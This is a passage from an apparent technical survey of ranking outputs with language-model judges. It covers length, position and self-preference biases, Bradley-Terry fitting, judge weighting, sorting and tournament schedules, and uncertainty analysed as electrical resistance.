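| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 81% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 72% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.05 | 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 51% | 0.93 | 0.87 |

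The bonus was positive for 13 of the 15 judges. It was large for five small or cheap models and close to zero for several of the strongest, although Opus 4.8 judged only one pool. Position bias favoured the first answer in ten judges and the second in five, and it was strong even in some judges that found all five of the best answers.

In a separate test on answers with equal content, GPT-4o mini chose the more elaborate one every time. It also always chose an answer with Markdown formatting over one without. But it penalised answers padded with obvious filler, so it seems to reward the appearance of substance more than length itself.

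Whether this preference causes mistakes depends on the outputs. LLMBar is a collection of human-labelled answer pairs, some of them designed to make the worse answer more attractive. In one such group, GPT-4o mini chose the longer answer in 40% of pairs, while human labellers chose it in only 13%. On ordinary pairs, the figures were 55% and 56%.

Newer models are also affected by the order of the options. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two research proposals in their TASTE benchmark, the probability a model gave its preferred proposal changed by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger shifts also tended to be less accurate, even though the accuracy scores averaged over both orders.

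Most of the fifteen judges favour elaboration, so a panel of them would tend to err together. Suppose several judges share a bonus of 1.32 for elaborate outputs and compare outputs that differ by 0.5 in quality. They err on 69% of pairs in which only the worse output is elaborate, 14% of pairs in which only the better one is, and 38% of pairs in which both or neither are. If a random half of the outputs are elaborate, the average error rate p is 40%. The correlation between two judges' errors is then 0.16 (the variance of the error rate across pairs, divided by p(1−p)). This one shared preference would therefore limit a panel of any size to the value of about six independent votes.

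### What swapping the presentation order removes

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. Let κ be the amount a judge adds to the score of the output shown first. DeepSeek-chat has κ = −2.4, so it strongly prefers the second output. If one output's score is higher by 1, this judge picks it 20% of the time when it comes first and 97% of the time when it comes second. The average is 58%, so a majority of many votes, split equally between the two orders, favours the better output.

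Swapping the order of the outputs removes the systematic error, but each vote still carries less information than an unbiased one. A judge without position bias would pick the better output 73% of the time. By a rough calculation, the biased judge needs nearly four times as many votes to rank this pair as reliably.

Swapping the order of the outputs doesn't remove a judge's preference for length, formatting or its own model's outputs, because these features stay with the output in either position. For the five judges with a large elaboration bonus, average recall stayed at 0.61 after a majority vote across both orders. Subtracting the part of each output's score predicted by its length raised recall to 0.85, as high as the full correction did.

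Position bias also interacts with the schedule. Suppose a swapping process uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, which prefers the first output (κ = 1.42), to order two outputs that differ by 1 in quality. If the process always shows the higher-placed output first, the list is right 83% of the time in the long run, because the judge's bias prevents a larger share of wrong swaps than of right ones. The list is right 60% of the time if the lower-placed output always comes first, and 66% if the presentation order is random. Without position bias, it would be right 73% of the time. Showing the higher-placed output first improves long-run accuracy with this judge but slows correction, and it would make the list less accurate with a judge that prefers the second output.

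### What comparisons alone cannot identify

An obvious remedy for length bias is to add a length term to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimate it from the votes. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that the votes contain no information about the size of this term. In their model, the log-odds that the judge prefers output a, shown first, to output b are

θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ,

where θ is quality and x is 1 for an elaborate output and 0 for a plain one. Now add any number δ to the quality of every elaborate output and subtract δ from c. The log-odds become

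(θₐ + δxₐ) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(xₐ − x_b) + κ,

and the δ terms cancel. The votes are therefore equally compatible with a neutral judge facing elaborate outputs that really are better, and with a biased judge facing elaborate outputs that are not. They determine κ and each output's total score θ + cx, up to a constant. In the example with six outputs, they could reveal the scores the judge uses but not how to divide them between quality and bonus.

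Software that fits this model still returns a value for c, because it combines the votes with a *prior*, an assumption about which values are plausible. The usual prior favours values of θ and c near zero. Writing φ for the total score θ + cx, the resulting estimate is

ĉ = λN Cov(φ, x) / (λN Var(x) + 1/τ²),

where N is the number of outputs, and λ and τ set how strongly the prior pulls θ and c towards zero. The estimate thus treats as bias whatever part of the total score goes together with elaboration. This is right only if elaboration has nothing to do with real quality. The bonuses in the table rest on the same assumption, which the construction of the pools makes roughly true.

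The study checked the proof on 48 pools of verdicts from four openly available models. It fixed c at different values, refitted all the qualities each time, and measured how much the log-likelihood of the verdicts fell, in nats. Moving c by up to 1 in either direction changed the log-likelihood by 0.0000 nats in every pool, even though the largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

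The remedy is to write the same content twice, once plainly and once elaborately, and to require the model to give both versions the same quality. Their qualities then cancel when the judge compares them, which leaves only c and κ, and showing the versions in both orders separates those two. Analysed this way, the same 48 pools did contain evidence about c, and it grew with the size of the pool:

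| Different contents in the pool | Each version has its own quality | Both versions share one quality |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

Even 10.8 nats means that the best value of c makes the votes about 49,000 times as likely as the worst value within 1 of it does. But the design assumes that the elaboration is worthless. If the longer version explained something that readers needed, the bias estimate would include a real improvement. The design also requires control over how the outputs are written, which leaderboard operators usually lack.

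### When correcting for length helps

Correcting for elaboration raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for the five judges with a large bonus. The gain was statistically significant only for Llama and Qwen, which judged ten pools each. The test cannot reach significance with five pools or fewer. The correction changed nothing for most of the strongest judges, since they already found all five best answers. It slightly hurt Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered the recall of a simulated unbiased judge from 0.86 to 0.79.

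The pools suit the correction because elaboration in them is unrelated to quality. In a simulation where the two were correlated, the correction helped less as the correlation rose, and began to hurt at a correlation of about 0.45. Under other settings, the turning point was between 0.22 and 0.60. Real texts can fall on either side of the turning point. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.43. On one group of LLMBar's misleading pairs, a correction for length and formatting raised GPT-4o mini's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. That correction was fitted using human labels, so the result doesn't show that the bonus could have been estimated without them.

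When nobody knows whether length reflects quality, the study proposes a test. A developer obtains trusted verdicts on a few pairs, from people or a strong judge, and applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected one does. The researchers tried this on 60 pools, drawing 100 different sets of trusted pairs from each. With five trusted pairs, the test wrongly approved the correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions. With ten or more, it made no such mistakes. Because the decisions come from only 60 pools, the true share of pools with such a mistake could still be as high as 6%.

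The test is conservative, so it often rejects corrections that would help. It accepted only 22% of the useful corrections with five trusted pairs and 59% with forty. Forty verdicts from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's whole ranking, although a developer could reuse them.

### Ranking models that weigh the judges

When several judges compare the same outputs, a ranking model can estimate how much each judge's vote should count. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge k a sensitivity γₖ in the Bradley-Terry formula:

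P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

The higher a judge's sensitivity, the smaller the differences it notices, and a judge with a sensitivity near zero is guessing. In one panel of eight language models, the fitted sensitivities ranged from 0.046 to 3.5. When two outputs differ by 1, the least sensitive judge picks the better one 51% of the time and the most sensitive picks it 97% of the time. If we don't know which of the two is better, a vote from the least sensitive judge multiplies the odds in favor of its choice by only 1.05, while a vote from the most sensitive multiplies them by about 33.

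The model estimates the scores and sensitivities together, without using any known correct answers. A judge gets a high sensitivity if its verdicts closely follow the common ranking. According to the paper, sensitivity therefore measures agreement with that ranking, not correctness.

This weighting helps when judges differ mainly in how noisy they are. With ten judges on older data from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), the weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with one based on human votes, compared with 0.970 for equal weights. In simulations with equal weights, the confidence intervals shrank around biased scores as comparisons accumulated, so they contained the true scores less and less often.

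But the model assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the scores and sensitivities. Treating nine judges with ρ = 0.3 as independent makes the error bars on their average vote too narrow by a factor of √3.4, or about 1.8. A shared bias is worse because it changes the common ranking the model uses to evaluate every judge. If most of the panel rewards length, a judge that ignores length disagrees with that ranking, and the model may give that judge less weight.

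In *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) allow judges to disagree systematically by adding a term to each judge's scores for the features that judge values more or less than the rest of the panel. In their example, three judges compare programming answers. A is correct but terse, B is polished but contains a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A programming expert ranks them A, B, C, while two general judges rank them B, A, C. Pooling the votes gives A only a 31% chance of beating B. Giving the judges different sensitivities can't represent this disagreement, because the expert ranks A and B in the opposite order from the general judges.

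The added term can, but the panel's consensus is still B, A, C. In this model the consensus is the average of the judges' scores, and the disagreement terms must average to zero across the panel. A bonus that every judge gives to long outputs therefore goes entirely into the consensus. If only some judges give it, the consensus still includes the bonus averaged over the whole panel.

A panel is more likely to expose *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour outputs from its own model or model family, because the other judges do not share it. If one judge scores an output far higher than the rest, the difference appears in its disagreement term. Yu and colleagues use the fitted terms to look for such affinities but treat them only as hypotheses, because a judge might value something in its own family's outputs that the others overlook, and the votes alone cannot show who is right.

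They also simulated an extreme case by adding a source that always favoured a fixed group of models and contributed about as many comparisons as the whole original panel. For each method, the table gives the correlation between the rankings before and after the addition, where 1 means the order did not change.

| Dataset | With disagreement terms | With sensitivities only | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
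| UltraFeedback | 0.62 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| MT-Bench | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Xu, Tan and colleagues' own data | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The disagreement terms helped on three of the four datasets, but much of the original order remained only on UltraFeedback, where results varied widely between runs. On the fourth dataset, all three methods ended with an order closer to the reverse of the original than to the original.

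### Judges at or below chance

If the error rate is above one half on every pair, sorting drives the list towards the reverse of the true order. Neighbour swapping at p = 0.6 behaves exactly as it would at p = 0.4 with the true order reversed. For 100 outputs, the list ends up with about 191 pairs that disagree with the reversed order, so about 4,759 of the 4,950 pairs (96%) are wrong, even though the judge errs on only 60% of comparisons. Majority voting also amplifies the errors, since a majority of 33 such votes is wrong about 88% of the time.

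Reversing every verdict would correct a panel that is consistently wrong, but the votes alone don't show whether a panel needs this correction. In the model of Xu, Tan and colleagues, changing the sign of every score and every sensitivity leaves all the probabilities the same. They rule out the reversed solution by assuming that sensitivities are positive. A consistently wrong panel thus produces the same votes as one that is consistently right about the opposite order, and only outside labels can distinguish the two.

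The judges in TASTE come close to this boundary. Of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, only the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored above chance, and only narrowly, at 60%. The other 18 were within two standard deviations of chance, and the lowest scored about 41%.

The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so these scores are uncertain. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs come from only 50 proposals, and one proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would have been roughly a 40% chance that at least one scored above this range. Fable 5's result is somewhat more convincing than that suggests, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. It rose by the same amount when the model scored each proposal separately.

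The labels are uncertain too. Each comes from a single researcher who spent about ten minutes on a proposal, including discussion. The labels and other researchers' scores agree on an estimated 77% of pairs. If the two are equally error-prone and err independently, each is wrong on about 13% of pairs, and a model that matches 60% of the labels would then be right on about 64% of pairs.

Some evidence suggests that a bias contributes to the low scores. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. On pairs written for the same question, 42% of the models' explanations still relied mainly on that criterion. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs.

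A score slightly below one half on 92 pairs is therefore not enough reason to reverse a judge's verdicts. A developer would need about 780 independent pairs with reliable labels to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge that is right 45% of the time from a coin toss at the 5% significance level.

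## Sorting and tournament methods used with language-model judges

Developers who rank outputs with a language model mostly choose which pairs to compare by using textbook sorting algorithms or sports tournament formats. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) began this line of work with search results in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*. They had a language model reorder the top 100 passages for each query from BM25, a keyword-matching formula. The models they used could not sort a whole list in one prompt. The 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2, for example, often returned only a few of the passages or listed them in numerical order. The models found it much easier to pick the more relevant of two passages, and only about 0.02% of their answers had the wrong format.

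Qin and colleagues' method, *Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, calls the model twice for each pair, with the passages in opposite orders. If the two answers agree, they decide the comparison, and otherwise it counts as a tie. Qin and colleagues tried three schedules of comparisons.

The first is a round robin over all pairs, in which a tie gives each passage half a point. All 4,950 comparisons for 100 passages can run at the same time.

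The second is heapsort, which arranges the passages in a binary tree where each one beats the two below it, so the best is at the top. It takes the top passage as the next in the ranking, replaces it with the last passage in the tree, and moves the replacement down until it beats both passages below it. Nearly every comparison depends on the previous verdict, so few can run at once.

The third schedule, the *sliding window*, is one pass of bubble sort, so it compares only adjacent passages. It starts at the bottom of the list, compares the last two passages, swaps them if the judge prefers the lower one, then moves up one place and repeats. With a perfect judge, one pass brings the best passage to the top and ten passes put the top ten in order.

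### Quicksort, knockouts and Swiss tournaments

Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues (2025), in *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?*, added quicksort. When only the top ten items are needed, quicksort skips any part of the list that cannot contain them. All the comparisons with one pivot can run together.

A knockout tournament eliminates the losers of each round, but a *Swiss tournament*, a format from chess, keeps every output in for all rounds. The first round is random, and each later round pairs outputs with similar numbers of wins. The comparisons therefore start out global and become more local, much as they do with a shrinking swap range, but a Swiss tournament counts wins instead of swapping outputs. A wrong verdict also changes which opponents an output meets next.

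The table gives the number of comparisons for 100 outputs. The heapsort and quicksort figures are typical counts from Wisznia and colleagues' experiments. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls.

| Method | Result | Comparisons | How many at once | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Full order | 4,950 | All | Global |
| Heapsort | Top ten | About 230 | Mostly one | Mixed, up to half the list |
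| Quicksort | Top ten | About 250 | Up to 99 | Global, then shorter |
| Sliding window, ten passes | Top ten | Up to 945 | One per pass | Local |
| Knockout | Winner | 99 | Up to 50 | Random, then among winners |
| Swiss, seven rounds | Rough full order | 350 | 50 | Random, then similar records |

Later systems have varied these schedules. *EcoRank* (2024) fits the sliding window to a fixed budget by starting the pass partway up the list. *ListK* (2026) runs knockouts in which each call compares several documents. With ten per call, 100 documents need 11 calls to produce a winner. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) first compares each candidate with its neighbours in a random ring, then compares all candidates with the k that did best, which takes on the order of nk comparisons for n candidates. *SABER-Math* (2026) uses Swiss pairing for 150 documents and forbids rematches, so some documents have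 no opponent in the later rounds. Others have kept pairwise comparisons but dropped sorting. Xiong and colleagues, for example, judged a sparse selection of pairs and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts.

### What the search experiments found

The search experiments score rankings by NDCG@10, which depends only on the first ten documents. It adds up their relevance, giving more weight to higher places, and divides by the best possible total, so a perfect top ten scores 100.

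With FLAN-UL2 as the judge, the three schedules of Qin and colleagues were almost equally good on a standard set of web searches from 2019. Comparing all pairs scored 72.4, heapsort 71.9 and ten sliding-window passes 72.7, while the starting order scored 50.6. On seven other collections, all pairs averaged 52.8, heapsort 49.8 and the sliding window 53.6. The sliding window scored higher than all pairs in both tests and used less than a fifth of the comparisons.

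But this lead comes from a single collection, Touché. Without it, comparing all pairs leads by 56.6 to 56.2. On Touché, the judge made BM25's order worse. Sliding-window passes lowered the score from 44.2 to 37.9, and comparing all pairs lowered it to 29.7. In one pass from the bottom, a document can rise many places but fall only one, so after ten passes none has fallen more than ten places. The sliding window therefore keeps more of the starting order, which helps when that order is better than the judge's.

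Wisznia and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. The table gives NDCG@10 for a small judge, FLAN-T5-XL. Their bubble sort is essentially the sliding window with repeated passes.

| Collection | Starting order | Heapsort | Quicksort | Bubble sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | 24.0 | 36.1 | 35.7 | 35.5 |
| DBpedia | 31.8 | 41.9 | 41.3 | 42.0 |
| NFCorpus | 32.2 | 35.3 | 34.9 | 35.1 |
| Touché | 44.2 | 28.4 | 28.3 | 42.8 |
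| TREC DL 2020 | 47.9 | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| TREC DL 2019 | 51.0 | 70.6 | 69.6 | 68.4 |
| TREC-COVID | 59.5 | 78.3 | 77.5 | 74.8 |
| SciFact | 67.9 | 71.0 | 66.3 | 71.3 |

Bubble sort is far ahead of heapsort on Touché but trails it by two to four points on the three TREC collections, where the judge improved the order most. Wisznia and colleagues suggest that bubble sort may benefit because comparisons of adjacent documents are more stable. The starting order seems a better explanation, since adjacent documents in a good ranking are the hardest to tell apart.

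Qin and colleagues reversed the starting order to see how much it mattered. Comparing all pairs still scored 72.4 on the 2019 searches, but the score for ten sliding passes fell from 72.7 to 64.8, and the score for a single pass fell from 57.6 to 26.0.

### Batching and caching

Wisznia and colleagues argue that the number of comparisons is the wrong measure of efficiency when the judge is a language model. A graphics processor can evaluate many prompts in one *batch*, and a program can *cache* a verdict, storing it to reuse when the same pair comes up again. They therefore count inferences, with each batch counted as one.

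On the 2019 searches, with the smaller FLAN-T5-Large as judge, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Comparisons | Inferences | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 231 | 231 | 65.0 |
| Quicksort, batches of up to 128 | 276 | 13 | 65.0 |
| Bubble sort with a cache | 844 | 388 | 63.4 |

Heapsort makes the fewest comparisons, but quicksort needs far fewer inferences when comparisons are batched. In a timed test with batches of 128, quicksort ran 5.5 times as fast. This improves speed and hardware use, but a developer who pays a provider by the amount of text would still pay for all 276 comparisons.

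Wisznia and colleagues say that caching leaves the final ranking unchanged. This is true if the judge would have repeated its answer. If the judge's errors are independent each time it compares the same pair, caching makes them persistent, and neighbour swapping could no longer correct earlier mistakes.

### Finding only the best output

Suppose a developer wants only the best output, and the judge errs on one comparison in five, whatever the pair. If the best output is in tenth place when a neighbour pass starts, it has to win nine comparisons in a row to reach the top, and its chance of doing so is 0.8⁹, or 13%. If the list continues below tenth place, it also has to beat the output carried up from below, which lowers its chance to 11%. In a knockout of sixteen, the best output has to win only four matches, and its chance is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

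With sixteen outputs, a full pass and a knockout both take 15 comparisons. The success of the pass depends on where the best output starts:

| Starting place of the best output | Wins needed in one pass | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 4 | 41% |
| 10 | 10 | 11% |
| 16 | 15 | 4% |
| Random | – | 24% |

The pass beats the knockout only if the best output starts in the first three places. A search engine's results may meet this condition, but eight or sixteen answers sampled from the same model are in no useful order.

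Further passes help if the errors are independent. Two full passes over a random list put the best output first 37% of the time, and three passes do so 47% of the time. With many passes the chance levels off at 75%, the same as for random neighbour swapping. But three passes take 45 comparisons, and a knockout with three votes per match finds the best output 64% of the time with the same number of comparisons. The growing-rounds tournament of Feige and colleagues finds it 65% of the time with 37 comparisons.

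Assuming a constant error rate understates how well the sliding window works for search. At p = 0.2, a given output would climb 90 places in one pass only about twice in a billion attempts. Yet when Qin and colleagues reversed the starting order, a single pass still scored 71.3 for the relevance of the top-ranked passage, compared with 78.3 from the normal order. Many queries have several highly relevant passages, and ranking any of them first earns a high score. The judge also probably errs much less often when only one of the two passages is relevant.

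### Tournaments among a model's own answers

Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, used a knockout tournament to grade answers as well as to pick a winner. In each match the judge scores both answers, and the higher-scoring one advances. An answer's final grade is the average of all its scores. They tested this with three Llama models on university exam answers and machine translations, and measured the correlation with human grades. The average correlation rose from 0.405 when the judge graded each answer alone to 0.475 in the knockout with both presentation orders. However, the largest model's correlation on translations fell from 0.397 to 0.268.

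These gains require more computation, since a knockout with both orders takes nearly two calls per answer and each prompt contains two answers. Sandan and colleagues also compared answers that lost in the first round with those that went further. The correlation was higher for answers with more matches on the exams (0.56 against 0.48) but lower on translations (0.15 against 0.23). The two groups contain answers of different quality, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of extra matches. The study tested no other sorting or tournament method.

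Guan and Du compared several formats with the same judge. In one task, GPT-5.2 wrote eight answers to each of 300 problems that asked for a legal chess move. The smaller GPT-5-mini then compared pairs of answers on five criteria, such as logical soundness and factual accuracy, in both presentation orders. Each match therefore took ten calls, and the majority verdict decided it.

| Method | Matches | Problems with a correct final answer |
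|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 0 | 57.3% |
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| All pairs, most wins | 28 | 75.7% |
| Perfect selection | – | 80.0% |

In double elimination, an answer drops out only after its second loss. The plain knockout achieved only 56% of the possible improvement over a single answer, while comparing all pairs achieved 81%, although Guan and Du conclude that the knockout captures most of the information in the full set of comparisons. Redrawing the knockout bracket at random five times gave results between 68.7% and 71.3%, so the gain from comparing all pairs is much larger than the variation between brackets. Whether that gain justifies four times as many calls depends on how serious a wrong answer would be. Guan and Du ran the all-pairs comparison only on this task. On another task, choosing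 the best chess move, neither double elimination nor Swiss was consistently better than a knockout.

Swiss and the knockout scored almost the same, which is unsurprising if each Swiss round pairs answers with equal records. Eight answers then leave four unbeaten after the first round, two after the second and one after the third, so the winner has won three matches in a row, as in a knockout. The five extra matches in Swiss are all between answers that have already lost, so they can improve the order of the other answers but can't affect which one wins.

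The judge picked the correct answer in 87.9% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. This accuracy depended on the five separate criteria. When Guan and Du replaced them with five repeated votes on which solution was better, the knockout's result fell from 70.0% to 61.7%. A single vote of this kind gave 59.3%, so repeating it added little. Guan and Du suggest that the repeated votes shared errors, while different criteria made the errors more varied.

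### Similar opponents or random ones

None of these experiments directly tests the trade-off between local and global schedules. The sliding window is local and quicksort is mostly global, but they also differ in how many comparisons they make and how much of the starting order they keep. A direct test would keep the judge, starting orders and number of comparisons fixed, vary only the distance between compared outputs, and measure the dislocation of the whole list. Nobody seems to have run such a test with a language-model judge.

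The closest experiment is in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026), where two openly available models judged 128 of their own answers to each problem in mathematics, coding and puzzles. An earlier method, V1, repeatedly pairs answers whose scores so far are similar. The paper's own method, SCORPIO, shuffles the answers into random groups, has the model score all the answers in a group in one call, and averages each answer's scores over many shuffles.

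They measured how often a wrong answer scored at least as high as a correct one. If this happens with probability m for some pair, they split m into two parts:

m = m² + m(1−m).

The first part is the squared *bias* and the second is the *variance*, which reflects how much the pair's order changes between runs. At m = 0.2, these are 0.04 and 0.16. As the method averages more scores, m moves towards 0 for most pairs but towards 1 for some. The variance then disappears, and the remaining bias comes from pairs that the method consistently gets wrong.

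At equal cost, random groups reduced the variance faster than pairing similar answers did. This held even when the random groups contained only two answers, so the larger groups were not the only cause. Buvanesh and colleagues think close pairs are harder to judge and therefore give less consistent results, as the Bradley-Terry model would predict. On the coding problems, however, pairing similar answers gave lower bias.

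This resembles the pattern for swap ranges, where distant comparisons converge faster and nearby ones eventually give a better order. But the mechanism is different, because both methods average scores instead of swapping outputs after a single verdict. The lower bias was clear only on the coding problems, and even there it did not give V1 a higher peak accuracy.

With random groups of four, SCORPIO chose a correct answer more often than the best alternative on mathematics and puzzles, by 2 to 7 percentage points at its peak. On coding, their peak accuracies were similar. Groups of eight increased the bias on coding problems, perhaps because comparing so many answers at once is harder. SCORPIO's peak accuracy was still 14.3 points below a perfect selector's on average. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error if they kept adding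 comparisons, so a better schedule alone could not remove most of that error.

### The top of the list or the whole order

A developer who wants only the best output can stop comparing an output once it is probably not the best. A full ranking requires determining the order of every pair of neighbouring outputs, including those near the bottom, so the two goals favour different comparison schedules.

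A knockout gives almost no information about the full order. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best of sixteen outputs has only an 8 in 15 chance of reaching the final, because it may meet the best output earlier. The eight outputs that lose in the first round are not ranked against each other. Similarly, ten sliding passes over 100 outputs put ten outputs in place but leave most of the other 90 in nearly their original order.

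Swiss tournaments recover more of the order, but not all of it. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) notes that with eight players, three rounds and no upsets, the first and last places are always right but the middle ones may not be. One player finishes with three wins, three with two, three with one and one with none, so the records do not fully rank the middle six. More rounds can help. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks models by their skill in simulated therapy, reports that four Swiss rounds gave nearly the same ranking as comparing all pairs, at about half the cost. If cost is proportional to the number of comparisons, that saving implies about nine models, so the result is little evidence about longer lists.

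Elmenreich and colleagues showed in 2009 simulations that the best method can depend on the goal. They designed an *iterated knockout* that finds a winner, then holds a new knockout among the outputs that have lost only to outputs already ranked, and repeats this until it has ranked the top half. It keeps all earlier results, so each new knockout needs only a few more matches. On 50 numbers with 10% noise, Swiss was more accurate over the whole list, but the iterated knockout was more accurate when only errors in the top half counted. The iterated knockout needed slightly more comparisons than Swiss.

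For a full ranking, the choice of standard sorting algorithm may matter less than the reliability of each comparison. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* tested quicksort and merge sort on existing votes about language models. For each pair, it drew votes until the evidence for one model met a 5% error tolerance. The table shows the share of the votes used and how well the final ranking agreed with all the votes. A random order would score about 50% on agreement.

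| Dataset | Models | Quicksort: votes used | Quicksort: agreement | Merge sort: votes used | Merge sort: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 15.0% | 61.9% | 14.4% | 60.8% |
| PPE | 19 | 29.7% | 58.4% | 28.1% | 59.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 11.5% | 74.9% | 12.2% | 75.0% |

Neither algorithm was consistently better, and both came within two percentage points of a Bradley-Terry ranking that used every vote. Allowing more errors on pairs that were nearly tied or needed many votes to decide cut the share of votes used to between 7% and 22%, and agreement always changed by less than one point. With a single vote per comparison, quicksort's mistakes would have moved models much further out of place.

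## Choosing pairs when scores are fitted to all the votes

A swapping process discards each verdict after acting on it, and a sorting algorithm keeps only the winner of each pair. Leaderboards such as Arena keep every vote and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the whole record. If output i won Yᵢⱼ of its mᵢⱼ comparisons with output j, the fit finds the scores that maximise

Σ [ Yᵢⱼ log P(i beats j) + (mᵢⱼ − Yᵢⱼ) log P(j beats i) ],

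where the sum runs over all pairs. Mao (2018), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, notes that this is essentially logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

At the maximum, each output's expected number of wins under the fitted scores equals its actual number. Wins against strong opponents therefore raise a score more than wins against weak ones. If every pair has the same number of votes, all outputs face the same opposition, and the fitted scores rank them by total wins, as in a round robin.

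The fitted scores also give win probabilities for pairs that nobody compared. Suppose A beat B in 8 of 10 votes and B beat C in 8 of 10. Each winner then leads by ln 4, or about 1.4, in score, so A leads C by about 2.8 and should beat it 94% of the time.

Some sets of votes have no finite best-fitting scores. If an output never lost, raising its score always improves the fit, so the score grows without limit. Ford proved in 1957 that a finite fit exists exactly when, for every way of dividing the outputs into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other (quoted in Han, Luo and Xu, 2026, *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*). A knockout with one vote per match always fails this condition, because the winner is unbeaten.

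### Uncertainty as electrical resistance

The schedule still matters because it determines how precisely the votes estimate each difference in score. If one output beats another with probability P, each vote on that pair carries information P(1−P) about the difference. This is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.11 if the better output wins 88% of the time, and 0.02 if it wins 98% of the time. With m votes on the pair, the variance of the estimated difference is about 1/(mP(1−P)). For an even pair with 100 votes, the variance is 0.04 and the standard error is 0.2, which corresponds to a standard error of five percentage points in the win rate.

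If the judges compared A with B and B with C, the estimate of A's lead over C is the sum of two independent estimates, so their variances add, as resistances do for resistors in series. If there are two separate routes from A to C, each gives an estimate. The best combination weights the estimates by their information (the inverse of variance), and the information adds, as conductance (the inverse of resistance) does for resistors in parallel.

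The analogy holds for any set of comparisons. Let eᵢ be the error in output i's fitted score, and zᵢ the number of wins it had beyond what its true score predicts. If the errors are small,

zᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ), with cᵢⱼ = mᵢⱼPᵢⱼ(1−Pᵢⱼ).

The same equations describe an electrical network in which zᵢ is the current fed into node i, eᵢ is the voltage at node i, and cᵢⱼ is the conductance of the wire between i and j. Random variation in the surplus wins gives the difference between two fitted scores a variance approximately equal to the *effective resistance* between their nodes, which is the resistance a meter would measure between them.

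*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian to show how the accuracy of fitted scores depends on the graph of comparisons. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) builds on work by Hendrickx and co-authors from 2019 and 2020, and expresses each pair's error in terms of resistance.

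Han and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all pairs at once with high probability. If the true scores stay within a fixed range, the error in the difference between i and j is at most a constant times

√(Rᵢⱼ log n) + (log n)²/λ₂.

Here Rᵢⱼ is the effective resistance when each wire's conductance is its number of votes. The *spectral gap* λ₂ is small if only a few weak links connect large parts of the graph. The theorem requires λ₂ to be much larger than (log n)². A chain of 100 outputs would need far more than 20,000 votes per link to meet this condition. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. In a chain, the fit estimates each link separately, so the resistance formula is accurate with far fewer votes.

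### A chain of neighbours and all pairs

If a developer has B votes for n outputs, each vote carries the same information I, and the votes compare only neighbours in the true order, then each of the n−1 neighbouring pairs gets B/(n−1) votes. The estimated score difference between two neighbours then has variance (n−1)/(BI). The estimated difference between the first and last outputs is the sum of n−1 such differences, so its variance is (n−1)²/(BI).

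If the developer spreads the votes evenly over all pairs, each wire has conductance c = 2BI/(n(n−1)). Any two outputs are connected by one direct wire and n−2 routes through a third output, each with conductance c/2. The total conductance is nc/2, which gives a variance of (n−1)/(BI) for every pair. The chain has the same variance between neighbours, but n−1 times as much between its ends.

The equality between neighbours follows from a theorem Ronald Foster proved in 1949, which says that if each wire's conductance is multiplied by the effective resistance between its ends, the products always add up to n−1. So if all votes are equally informative, any schedule that links all the outputs gives the compared pairs an average variance of (n−1)/(BI), where the average is taken over the votes.

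For 100 outputs and 10,000 votes on nearly even pairs, the standard errors are as follows:

| Pairs compared | Between typical neighbours | Between first and last |
|---|---|---|
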